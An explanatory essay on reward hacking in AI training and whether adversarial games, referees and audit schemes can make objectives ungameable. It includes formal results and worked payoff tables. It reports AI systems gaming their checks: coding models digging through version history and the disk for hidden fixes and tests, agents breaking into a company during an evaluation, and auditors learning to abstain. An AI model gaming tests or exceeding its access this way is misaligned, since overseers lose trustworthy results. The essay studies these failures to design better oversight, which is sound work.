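# Designing AI training objectives as games: whether rules, referees and opponents can prevent gaming

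## What gaming an objective means, and the proposal to make the objective a game

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a program or a person scores what it did, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that led to high scores more likely. The score is called the reward. Researchers call the system a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing actions or outputs, and training searches for a policy with a high expected reward. Language models are trained this way after they have learned to predict text. Their actions are answers or computer commands, and the reward may come from software tests, a human rater or another model.

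The designer's aim enters this loop only through the numbers. The true return of a policy π, written J_true(π), is how well π does what the designer wants. J_proxy(π) is the expected reward that the training process measures and tries to increase. Designers can rarely measure the true return in full, so they train on a proxy and hope that the two rise together. Gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a policy raises J_proxy while leaving J_true unchanged or lowering it.

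The standard example of gaming an objective is a boat race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the video game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that points would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its score, the only measure used in training, was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

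*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) traces the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding steps towards a goal because the goal itself is reached too rarely to learn from. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. In the simplest version of that form, the bonus for each step equals the change in some fixed measure of position, so the bonuses around a closed loop add up to zero. In CoastRunners, however, the targets came back after every lap, so the boat could collect more reward each time it circled.

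Rewarding the outcome instead of the steps does not remove the difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and received reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. To rule this out, the designer has to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. It is easy to leave out one such condition. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they had collected about 60 examples by 2020. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for exploits that target a reward or a measuring mechanism, and treats specification gaming as the broader class.

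### The same problem in language models

The problem is easiest to see today in coding, where tasks come with a convenient proxy. The training environment gives the model a past version of a software project and a description of a bug, then rewards it for passing a hidden set of tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested recent coding models on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, running each model three times on each task. The tasks came from real bugs that programmers had since fixed, but Gui had blocked network access and removed the later fixes from the project's history, so the models had no existing fix to find.

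Nearly every model looked anyway. A model typically began with an honest attempt, and when that stalled, it searched the version history for commits made after the date of the task. If that failed, it tried to recover deleted material from the version-control system's raw storage, which programmers don't normally work with directly. It then searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the source code or the hidden tests. Models did this mostly on the hardest problems and rarely on easy ones.

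Gui infers that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer, but Gui observed only the finished models, not their training. The explanation is plausible because developers usually build such an environment by copying a whole project and winding it back to an earlier date. This does not delete the later commits, so a carelessly prepared copy can still contain the fix. A copied fix passes tests that check only whether the code works, so training reinforces copying just as it would reinforce a real solution.

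*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that this behaviour is a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models. It argues against blaming sloppy environments or expecting more training to fix the problem. In its experiments, frontier models scored well on the visible reward but did worse on a hidden safety objective, even without any training on the task, and reinforcement learning did not correct the failures.

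Goodhart's law, a general principle older than machine learning, states that a measure stops being a good measure once people (or algorithms) optimise for it. The EA Forum's entry on the law gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish. A long list of papers was some evidence of good work before the rule, but the rule gives researchers a reason to split one paper into three or send flawed work to undemanding journals.

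The law is pressing for AI because optimisers keep getting better. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and settle for something close to the intended behaviour, while a stronger one finds it, so a reward that is adequate one year can be inadequate the next. Learning the reward from people instead of writing it down does not prevent this by itself. Krakovna and colleagues cite an experiment in which human evaluators judged a simulated hand through a camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

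### Making the objective a game

Developers usually respond to a discovered exploit by patching it, for example by adding a missing condition or deleting a leaked file, and then retraining. Critics describe this as a contest between human effort and machine search, in which only machine search grows every year. More exploits also become possible as agents work for longer and with more tools. These critics therefore expect patching only to delay gaming.

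Proponents of making the objective a game hold that Goodhart's law really applies only to static objectives. If the objective is the outcome of a game against other agents who can adapt, they argue, those agents will respond to any trick the policy finds, so the policy cannot keep relying on it. The opponents only have to keep producing cases where the current trick fails, because a policy that keeps winning must then be one that generalises. They don't have to improve the scoring rule deliberately. Proponents think this is the basic reason workable schemes for supervising very capable systems tend to have several players. Their usual example is debate between two models.

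A more familiar version of the idea comes from video games. Lists of specification gaming closely resemble lists of exploits that players have found in commercial games, and game studios have people who specialize in dealing with them: designers who build scoring systems, testers who try to break them, and speedrunners, players who hunt for glitches that let them finish faster. So perhaps AI developers should hire game designers to write objectives and exploit hunters to attack them. As the proposal's own author recognized, once the trained system finds exploits better than human testers do, the testers must be AI systems too.

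The most ambitious version of the proposal trains the policy and the referee, meaning whatever turns behaviour into reward, against each other. If the two are about equally strong, a gain in the power of machine search helps the referee as much as the policy. The idea is modelled on the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones, each improving because the other does. Such pairs are hard to keep in balance because one side tends to overpower the other, but they have worked often enough to make the idea worth taking seriously.

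### A small example

Game theory provides terms for stating what such a design is supposed to achieve. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Suppose one player is a coding system that can either solve a task or exploit the tests, and the other is an auditor that can either check the work for exploits or let it through. The system gets 4 for passing, minus 1 for effort if it does the work honestly. An exploit takes no effort and gives the system 4 if it goes unnoticed and 0 if the auditor catches it. The auditor gets 4 for a genuine solution, 2 for a caught exploit and 0 for a missed one, minus 1 if it checks. In each cell, the system's payoff comes first.

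| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **System solves the task** | 3, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **System exploits the tests** | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |

No cell of this table is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. If the system always solves, the auditor does better to stop checking. If the auditor stops checking, the system does better to exploit. The auditor then does better to check again, and the system to go back to solving. In the only equilibrium, both players randomise. The auditor checks a quarter of the time, which makes exploiting worth 4 × 3/4 = 3 to the system, the same as solving. The system exploits half the time, which gives the auditor a payoff of 2 whether or not it checks. Best play by both sides therefore produces exploits in half the answers, even though the opponent is alert and the payoffs look sensible.

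The outcome changes if the auditor moves first and commits to a checking rate. When one player commits to a strategy and the other plays its best response, the result is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. If the auditor commits to checking slightly more than a quarter of all answers, the system's payoff from exploiting is slightly less than 3, so its best response is to solve every time. The auditor's payoff rises from 2 to almost 3.75. It checks hardly more often than before, but the exploits stop because it has committed not to check less when the system is solving.

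Changing the auditor's payoffs can have the same effect. Suppose the game is made zero-sum, so that the auditor receives the negative of whatever the system gets. The auditor's payoff then no longer includes a penalty for checking, and in every Nash equilibrium of the new game the system solves the task while the auditor checks at least a quarter of the time. Zero-sum games are also convenient because, with two players who may randomise, the payoffs don't depend on who commits first. This partly explains why so many of the designs in later sections are zero-sum.

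The example also shows that "use a game" is too loose a description of the proposal. Any such design needs payoff rules, which attach numbers to outcomes; an opponent, which looks for weaknesses and may be a person, a separate model or a copy of the policy itself; and a referee, which decides which outcome has occurred. CoastRunners had payoff rules and a referee (the game's scoring code) but no opponent looking for exploits like the one in the lagoon. In the table, the opponent is the auditor, and the referee is only implied by the lower left cell, where the system gets 0 on the assumption that a check identifies an exploit.

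### The first reply

An obvious objection is that someone or something must decide whether a given behaviour was an exploit, or which adversarial examples count as fair, and that decision is itself a proxy for what the designer wants. The game therefore moves the proxy from a written rule to the evaluator's judgment. A policy under pressure to win will learn what the evaluator rewards, including behaviour it rewards by mistake.

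The objection is stronger when we compare the proposal with image generators, where one network learns to separate real photographs from fakes and a supply of real photographs shows whether its answers are right. For exploits, there is often no comparable set of known examples. Suppose a designer asks for a walking robot and gets a round one that tumbles along. Whether this is a clever solution or a cheat depends on what the robot was for, perhaps on whether it has to carry anything fragile, and the designer may never have written that down. Krakovna and colleagues likewise say that surprising solutions lie on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, with no objective way to tell them apart. Over training, the referee and policy could also come to miss the same part of the task, with the referee setting plausible tests and the policy passing them.

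A related argument is that equal computing power does not make the policy and the referee equal if the referee runs out of evidence to learn from. The policy can always get more feedback from the referee by making more attempts. The referee learns what people want from a limited set of labelled cases, and it needs a human to label the doubtful ones.

Defenders of the game have two answers. The first is that checking is often easier than producing, so a referee as strong as the policy may stay ahead of it while knowing less. An auditor who receives a precise accusation, with the altered line of code attached, has far less to do than one who must search the whole program. The second is that many of the worst cases are clear. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, people could see that this was out of bounds without a subtle theory of human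 values, but the reward did not include that judgement.

The objection seems right as far as it goes, because an opponent cannot create knowledge of the designer's aim that no part of the system has. It leaves open how much gaming comes from missing knowledge and how much from knowledge that the scoring failed to use. A game could greatly reduce the second kind, but how much it does depends on the referee, so calling a design "ungameable" means little until one knows what the referee has to get right.

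### Three standards of "ungameable"

People who call an objective ungameable may mean quite different things by it.

Under the **strict** standard, no change of policy raises the reward while lowering the true return. Formally, no pair of policies π and π′ among those under consideration has J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π). CoastRunners fails this standard because switching from finishing the race (π) to circling in the lagoon (π′) raises the reward and lowers the true return. The standard covers every pair, including pairs of bad policies that no well-trained system would end up with.

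The **equilibrium** standard requires only that best play produce the intended behaviour. The game in the table meets this standard if the auditor commits in advance, but not if both players choose freely. A design can meet the equilibrium standard and still fail the strict one. Suppose the table had a third strategy, an honest attempt that fails, with a net payoff of −1 to the system. Switching from honest failure to exploitation would then raise the system's reward, and it would harm the designer if an undetected fake repair is worse than an admitted failure. The equilibrium would not change, because solving the task would still be the best reply to a committed auditor.

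All this assumes that the system can solve the task. If it can't, its best honest option is to give up, for a payoff of 0. Exploiting then has a higher expected payoff unless every answer is checked or detection carries a penalty. Gui found that exploit attempts were concentrated on the problems where honest work had stalled. Some designers therefore want to let the system report that a task is impossible, and to reward it when it is right.

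The **practical** standard is the most modest. It requires that exploiting the objective be harder than doing the task, where difficulty means how much search it takes to find an exploit, plus any reward lost in pursuing it. An objective that meets this standard for one optimiser can fail it for a stronger one, even if the reward is unchanged.

It also has to hold throughout training. Exploitation had no prospect of success in Gui's sealed environment, so that environment was sound by the practical standard. The models still spent their effort trying to exploit it, as one would expect if they had learned the habit somewhere it was rewarded.

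## Why almost no fixed reward is ungameable, and what an opponent changes

The strict standard comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the first formal treatment of the problem. The paper defines two reward functions as hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if they rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when their true returns differ, but it never scores the worse one higher.

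A constant reward, which gives every policy the same score, passes this test automatically. So does a reward equivalent to the true one, meaning one that puts all policies in the same order. Neither is much use, because an agent can't learn from a constant reward, and a designer who could write down an equivalent reward wouldn't need a proxy. The remaining question is whether any proxy between these two also passes.

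Some omissions from a proxy reward seem to be safe and others not. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans some subset of three rooms (attic, bedroom and kitchen), each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together.

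Even the safe omission becomes unsafe once the robot can randomise. Suppose it tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Its expected proxy reward and expected true return are both 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen gives a proxy reward of 0 and a true return of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

This is an instance of Skalse and colleagues' main theorem. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two non-constant rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other on that set of policies are also equivalent on it. Roughly, a set is open if you can change the action probabilities of any policy in it slightly, in any direction, and stay in the set. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, so a proxy is unhackable there only in the two useless cases.

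### Why a correct ranking of actions is not enough

A task that ends after one action shows the reason. Suppose actions a, b and c have true returns of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy returns of 0, 2 and 3. The proxy overvalues b but still ranks the three actions correctly. A policy that chooses a or c with equal probability has an expected return of 1.5 under both measures, while always choosing b has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 2. The proxy therefore ranks b above the mixed policy, though b is worse.

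In true return, b is worth as much as a mix of a and c with a one-third chance of c, but in proxy return it is worth as much as a mix with a two-thirds chance. If the chance of c is between those two figures, the mix has a higher true return than b but a lower proxy return. With a at 0 and c at 3, the only proxy return for b that removes this error is 1, which reproduces the true returns. More generally, a proxy that avoids such errors can differ from the true returns only in its zero point and its unit.

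Longer tasks work the same way because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. The return is the sum, over every state s and action a, of the reward R(s, a) multiplied by the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. Policies with equal return therefore lie on a flat surface in the space of these visit counts. Two different rewards usually have surfaces at different angles, and where they cross, some nearby policies are better by one reward and worse by the other.

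In the one-step example, we can start from any policy that sometimes takes each action, raise the probability of b by 0.02, and lower those of a and c by 0.01 each. The proxy return then rises by 0.01 and the true return falls by 0.01. Such steps can be ruled out only if the two rewards' surfaces of equal return are parallel, in which case the rewards rank policies either identically or in exactly reverse order. Because of linearity, this conclusion extends from one small neighbourhood to the whole set, so the theorem needs only an open subset.

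The theorem still applies if we consider only policies within some small distance of the best, on the assumption that training would not settle on bad ones, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Skalse and colleagues show that this is because both sets contain open sets.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. If the system may only choose a, b or c outright, a proxy that assigns them 0, 0 and 3 is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward, because it ties a with b but reverses no ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a proxy exists for any true reward on any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof used but did not state, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so two rewards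 that are not constant must rank the policies either in the same order or in opposite orders.

The finite case is of little help for a language model, because training adjusts its probabilities continuously. The policies a neural network can represent need not contain an open set either, since it has far fewer parameters than there are situations it might face. But a lemma in *Imperfect World Models* suggests that reversals can still occur, because finding one only requires a direction in which one return increases and the other decreases. The same calculus applies to a network's parameters. Unless the gradients of the two returns point the same way, or one of them is zero, some small update raises the proxy and lowers the true return.

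Still, training won't necessarily take a bad step just because one exists. In the one-step example, the proxy's best policy is c, which is also the right one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the general point that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable isn't enough to predict whether the trained policy will do well, badly or catastrophically. Skalse and colleagues think their definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable on the basis of behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return. Most such behaviour would never come up. For example, a dishwashing robot is unlikely to solve climate change. But the theorem does rule out certifying a proxy as safe for every path that training might take.

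### Adding an opponent

Skalse and colleagues consider only fixed rewards. The extension to games below is a new, unpublished derivation, so every step is included for the reader to check.

The three actions and their true returns stay the same, but the reward now depends on an opponent with two possible replies. Reply 1 gives rewards of 0, 4 and 3 for a, b and c, which is far too much for b. Reply 2 gives 2, 0 and 3, which corrects the excess for b but is too much for a. The opponent sees the policy's probabilities and picks the reply that gives the policy the lower expected reward.

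| Probability of a, b, c | True return | Reply 1 pays | Reply 2 pays | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Training on reply 1 alone would lead to the exploit b, whereas training on the worst case leads to c. No mixture does better, because the worst case can't exceed the average of the two replies. That average gives rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for a, b and c, so it reaches 3 only when the policy always takes c. The game therefore meets the equilibrium standard, under which best play has to produce the intended behaviour, even though neither reply gives the true returns.

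Reply 2 alone would also have led to c, so the game helped by sparing the designer from having to know which of the two rewards was dangerous. But one of the replies still had to give b a low reward. If reply 2 had given a, b and c rewards of 2, 4 and 3, both replies would have rewarded b too highly, and b would have had the highest worst-case reward.

The strict standard still fails, as the last two rows of the table show. Moving from the first of these mixtures to the second raises the worst-case reward from 0.3 to 1.2 but lowers the true return from 1.2 to 1.1.

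Reply 2 is the opponent's best reply to both mixtures. Wherever it is the best reply, the game's payoff is reply 2's fixed linear reward, which ranks a above b although the true order is the reverse. Any game of this kind with finitely many replies divides into similar regions, because each reply is a linear reward and two different replies tie only along flat boundaries. A single reply is best throughout each open region between these boundaries, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies there. The game is hackable unless the payoff in each region is constant or ranks policies exactly as the true return does. With infinitely many replies there may be no such regions, but the gradient argument still works at almost every policy.

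A game passes the strict test only if its worst-case payoff rises with the true return throughout, except that it may level off at the top. This is because the worst-case payoff changes continuously from region to region and, as a minimum of linear functions, can be flat only at its highest value. For example, suppose the opponent has two replies, one giving the true returns of 0, 1 and 3 and the other always giving 2. The worst-case payoff is then the true return capped at 2. The opponent makes this cap possible, which no single fixed reward could do, but one of its replies is already the true return.

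If the opponent instead ignores the policy and plays reply 1 with a fixed probability of 7/16, the average rewards are 1.125, 1.75 and 3, which equal 1.125 plus 0.625 times the true returns. This mixture is a perfect proxy, even though each reply alone gives a bad one. But nobody could work out 7/16 without knowing the true returns, and the opponent has no incentive to find it, because every mixture of replies gives a reward of 3 against c.

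### Guarantees relative to a known policy

If the strict standard is too demanding, a weaker one can be used. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that people choose proxies that look sensible for ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. But an AI system trained to maximise it learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

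Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define good proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as normal human driving. A proxy is good if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. This definition ignores reversals between other pairs of policies and covers only cases where training leaves the designer worse off than before.

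It also leads to a bound. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, and let χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measure how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the old one's. Then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The proxy can be split into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. In the worst case, the new policy exploits the remainder as much as the size of its change from the base policy allows. The bound holds only if the new policy never does anything the base policy never does, so it does not cover wholly new exploits.

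Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that subtracts from the proxy reward a penalty for diverging from the base policy. One of their tests used a simulator of insulin dosing, with a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin. The base policy had a true return of −72.6 (in thousands), and training on the proxy alone lowered it to −599. With the penalty, the return was −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. The penalty common in language-model training, which compares action probabilities instead of the states reached, gave −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy. Both penalty results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because they could measure the true return in the simulator, but a designer usually couldn't identify it.

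Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the same setting into a game. The policy moves first, and an opponent then picks the worst reward function among all those that have correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. They solve the opponent's problem exactly and obtain a bound in the same units:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

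Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, this bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.2, compared with 0.19 from the earlier bound. If the policy moved further to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 10, the worst case is a loss of 1, compared with 1.12 under the earlier bound. The same proxy gain can therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on how far the policy moved to achieve it.

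In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method. This is unsurprising, because Liu and colleagues designed their method to raise worst-case returns. The guarantee depends on the true reward being among those the opponent can choose. Someone also has to supply a value of r, which is a fact about the true reward, and estimating it requires cases in which people have judged what the behaviour was really worth.

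### The shortage of information

The same dependence appears in every version so far, including in the reply that exposed b, the figure of 7/16 and the value of r. This supports the view that gaming is fundamentally a problem of information, because the policy can always get more feedback from its referee, but the referee has only a limited number of human labels.

That feedback reveals the referee's mistaken rewards to the policy as clearly as its correct ones. More computing power would let the referee generate more attempts of its own, but not the labels for them. In the example, an opponent could search for replies forever without discovering that b is worth 1, not 4.

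On this view, training a referee against a policy should work for a while and then fail as optimisation grows stronger. Treating the reward as uncertain does not solve the problem, because the designer must still supply the missing knowledge, now as a list of candidate rewards, initial probabilities for them and evidence to distinguish between them.

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi tries to measure how much communication is needed for people and AI systems to agree on how good each outcome is. They exchange messages until their estimates probably agree to within a small margin. For one task and two fully rational parties, the number of messages grows at most in proportion to the number of possible states of the task, plus a term that depends on the precision required. This bound can be impractically large, since a task with just 50 independent yes-or-no features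 has about 10¹⁵ states.

In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026), Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" with large task spaces and finite samples, because samples systematically miss rare states with high losses. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in a million ordinary attempts. A referee's training set of 10,000 randomly chosen cases has about a 1 percent chance of including it, but a policy that gets more reward in that situation can bring it about deliberately.

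Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use economics to reach a similar conclusion. They prove that an optimised agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out, assuming, among other things, that quality has many dimensions, evaluation is finite and the agent has limited resources. They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because the number of tool combinations grows much faster than the budget for checking them. Going from 10 tools to 100, for example, raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 4,950.

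How bad this is in practice depends on what the evaluation leaves out. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that reducing a rich aim to a single number does not by itself make hacking inevitable, since a number can rank outcomes perfectly for a particular task. Hacking requires both an error in the score and an optimiser able to exploit it. A language model acting as referee has also already read trillions of words, many of them about what people want and object to, and that knowledge is much cheaper than expert labels.

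The main counterargument, made by defenders, is that checking work is often easier than producing it, so the referee may learn more from each label than the policy learns from each reward. This seems right for tasks where people can say what success is, such as finding a proof or repairing a program. It helps much less where they can't, because even an easy check needs a criterion.

Nayebi advises directing oversight at the parts of the task space where mistakes would be most dangerous, rather than trying to cover the whole space evenly. An opponent that searches for dangerous failures could help direct that oversight, provided someone can recognise such a failure when the opponent finds one.

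## Payoff rules: audits, penalties and rewards for honest reports

The most familiar way to discourage cheating is to check some of the work and punish any cheating found. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, gave this idea its standard economic form. If an offence brings a gain of G, the punishment is a loss of F, and the chance of getting caught is q, then someone who cares only about average results will offend when G is greater than q × F. The public influences q through its spending on police and courts, and it sets F by law.

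On this account, the chance of detection (q) and the size of the punishment (F) can substitute for each other. Halving q and doubling F leaves q × F unchanged, so if checks are expensive and punishments are cheap, the public should check rarely and punish hard. The same reasoning is attractive in AI training, where a careful audit uses expert time or computing power, while assigning a large negative reward takes almost no resources.

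But this reasoning depends on the public choosing q and sticking to it. In an inspection game, the inspector is a player with its own payoffs and inspects only when doing so benefits it. The earlier table of a coding system and an auditor showed a small inspection game, and half the answers in it were exploits even though both sides played their best strategies.

### Why a harsher penalty may not help

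*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to two models in training. A solver produces an answer, which is either aligned (what the designer wants) or misaligned, and an auditor decides whether to audit it. The solver gets r_A for an aligned answer or an unaudited one, and the lower amount r_M if an audit exposes a misaligned answer. It also gets a bonus Ω for any misaligned answer, audited or not, because ordinary training tends to reward answers that merely sound right. The auditor gets r_catch for exposing a misaligned answer, loses r_fp for auditing an aligned one, and loses r_audit for every audit.

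This example uses r_A = 1, r_M = −1, Ω = 0.5, r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.2 and r_fp = 0.6. Each cell lists the solver's payoff first.

| | Auditor audits | Auditor does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned answer** | 1, −0.8 | 1, 0 |
| **Misaligned answer** | −0.5, 0.8 | 1.5, 0 |

The designer prefers the top right cell, where answers are good and nothing is spent on audits. But there the solver can gain 0.5 by switching to misaligned answers, and the players' best replies then cycle through all four cells without settling, as in the earlier table. The same cycle occurs whenever the temptation Ω is positive but smaller than r_A − r_M, catching a misaligned answer is worth more than an audit costs, and auditing a good answer has some cost.

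The only equilibrium is again a mixed one, with both players randomising. An aligned answer always pays the solver r_A. A misaligned one pays r_A + Ω, minus r_A − r_M if the auditor audits it. The two are equal on average when

p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M) = 0.5 / 2 = 0.25.

The auditor gets nothing if it stays idle. An audit pays (1 − p_align) × r_catch − p_align × r_fp − r_audit on average, which is zero when

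p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp) = 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5.

Suppose the designer tries to reduce misaligned answers, which occur half the time, by changing r_M from −1 to −3. The audit rate falls to 0.5/4 = 0.125, and the solver is aligned exactly as often as before. This is because r_M appears only in the solver's payoffs, while the solver's equilibrium behaviour depends on what makes the auditor indifferent. If the harsher penalty pushed alignment above one half, the auditor would lose on average by auditing and would cut back until misbehaviour was worthwhile again. The average punishment for a misaligned answer is 0.5 both before the change (0.25 × 2) and after it (0.125 × 4).

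The designer ends up worse off in one respect, because misaligned answers that escape an audit rise from 37.5 to about 44 percent of all answers.

Agarwal and colleagues don't claim this result as new. Game theorists call it the paradox of penalties and have long argued about how far it holds outside the simplest version of the game. In the laboratory experiments Agarwal and colleagues cite, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but people tempted to offend responded to them more than the equilibrium predicts. Trained models might also respond more than predicted, at least for a while.

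In equilibrium, the way to get better answers is to change the auditor's payoffs. The share of misaligned answers is (r_fp + r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp), so raising r_catch from 1 to 15.4 would cut it from 50 to 5 percent. It reaches zero only if the auditor loses nothing by auditing a good answer. This assumes that the solver and auditor don't collude, for example by staging errors for the auditor to catch.

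### Committing to audits

Becker's reasoning works again if the designer can commit to an audit rate. At any fixed rate above 0.25, the solver's best reply in the original game is to be aligned every time. With r_M at −3, a fixed rate of 0.13 is enough. Since the designer writes the training code, it may seem odd to let the auditor choose the rate.

The designer can set how often an auditor looks for flaws, but that doesn't determine how well it looks. If the auditor is itself a model in training and its searches rarely earn reward, it will learn to report that it found nothing. Agarwal and colleagues propose a way around this for cases where a more expensive judge is available. The auditor screens every answer from the solver, and the judge examines all the flagged answers and each unflagged one with some probability ρ. The random draw happens after the auditor decides, and neither model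 sees it, so an auditor that flags nothing can't hide the solver's errors and can lose reward for each miss the judge finds.

The required size of ρ depends on the judge. Suppose the judge condemns 90 percent of misaligned answers and mistakenly condemns 10 percent of aligned ones, and the auditor never flags anything. With r_M = −1, a verdict against the solver costs it 2, so misalignment raises its average loss by ρ × (0.9 − 0.1) × 2. This exceeds the temptation of 0.5 if ρ is above 0.31. With r_M = −3, the threshold falls to 0.16, so in this case harsher penalties reduce the ρ needed, as in Becker's account.

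The guarantee can still fail if the auditor is bad enough. If it flags every aligned answer and no misaligned ones, with ρ at 0.1, the judge rules against 9 percent of misaligned answers and 10 percent of aligned ones, so the penalty pushes the solver toward misaligned answers. Agarwal and colleagues derive the general condition and note that the judge's accuracy on the answers it sees may differ from its overall accuracy.

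### Changing the payoffs during training

In their main experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested repeated changes to the payoffs, rather than random review, as a response to the missing equilibrium. Models in training adjust gradually, so a controller that revises the payoffs as the models adjust might keep the pair near the top right cell of the table, even though no fixed payoffs would make that cell stable.

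The solver and the auditor were both Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver received a programming task and either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor received the task and the program, and either abstained or wrote a single test that the program should fail if it had a bug. In each of 80 rounds, the controller picked one of eight payoff tables, trained the solver and then the auditor under it, and measured the results on held-out tasks. It picked tables by Thompson sampling, favouring those that had done well recently but still trying those whose results were uncertain.

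The controller compared outcomes using scores that represented the designer's preferences. A correct, unflagged program scored 1, a caught error 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1.

On 200 held-out tasks with eight attempts each, the adaptive system reduced wrong programs from 61.9% of samples to 28.6%. The final share was 59.8% with the default payoff table held fixed, 60.8% with a fixed table of zeros and ones, and 62.2% when the solver trained alone for the same number of steps. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, the adaptive system gave wrong programs on 56.75% of tasks, compared with 84% for the fixed zero-one table.

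Most of this improvement seems to come from the solver learning when to give up. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt every LiveCodeBench task, it failed 85 percent of them, about the same as the original model. It failed 99 percent of the tasks on which it would have abstained, so it was declining the right ones. On the held-out training-type tasks, it failed 58 percent overall and 86 percent of those on which it would have abstained.

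Knowing when to give up is useful, especially because coding models tend to look for exploits when honest work stalls. Scored by the designer's own table, the adaptive system's average value on the held-out tasks also rose from below zero to a steady positive level, while the system with the fixed zero-one table ended near zero and the one with the default table stayed negative. The gain did not carry over to LiveCodeBench, where the adaptive system solved fewer tasks than the one with the fixed zero-one table and had a lower total value than the original model. This is probably because the table gives 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 for an abstention, so a solver with a good auditor can score more by submitting a wrong program than by declining the task. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the drop to more frequent abstention and suggest recalibrating the values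 for the new tasks.

In the run with the default payoff table, the auditor was abstaining 99.7 percent of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues explain this by the logic of the inspection game, in which the auditor had less to catch because the solver had improved. This can only be part of the explanation, because about 60 percent of the solver's held-out samples were still wrong at the end. The default table also penalized the auditor 2 points for an invalid test and 1 point for a false alarm, but gave no penalty for abstaining on a buggy program. A weak auditor that often wrote bad tests would have learned to abstain even with plenty of bugs to find.

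Fixed rewards for abstaining carry a similar risk. When a solver trained alone got 0.1 for abstaining, 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, it ended up abstaining on 97.5 percent of the held-out tasks. Training got stuck at this outcome even though the payoffs did not favour it, since attempting a task had a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of success was above one in ten.

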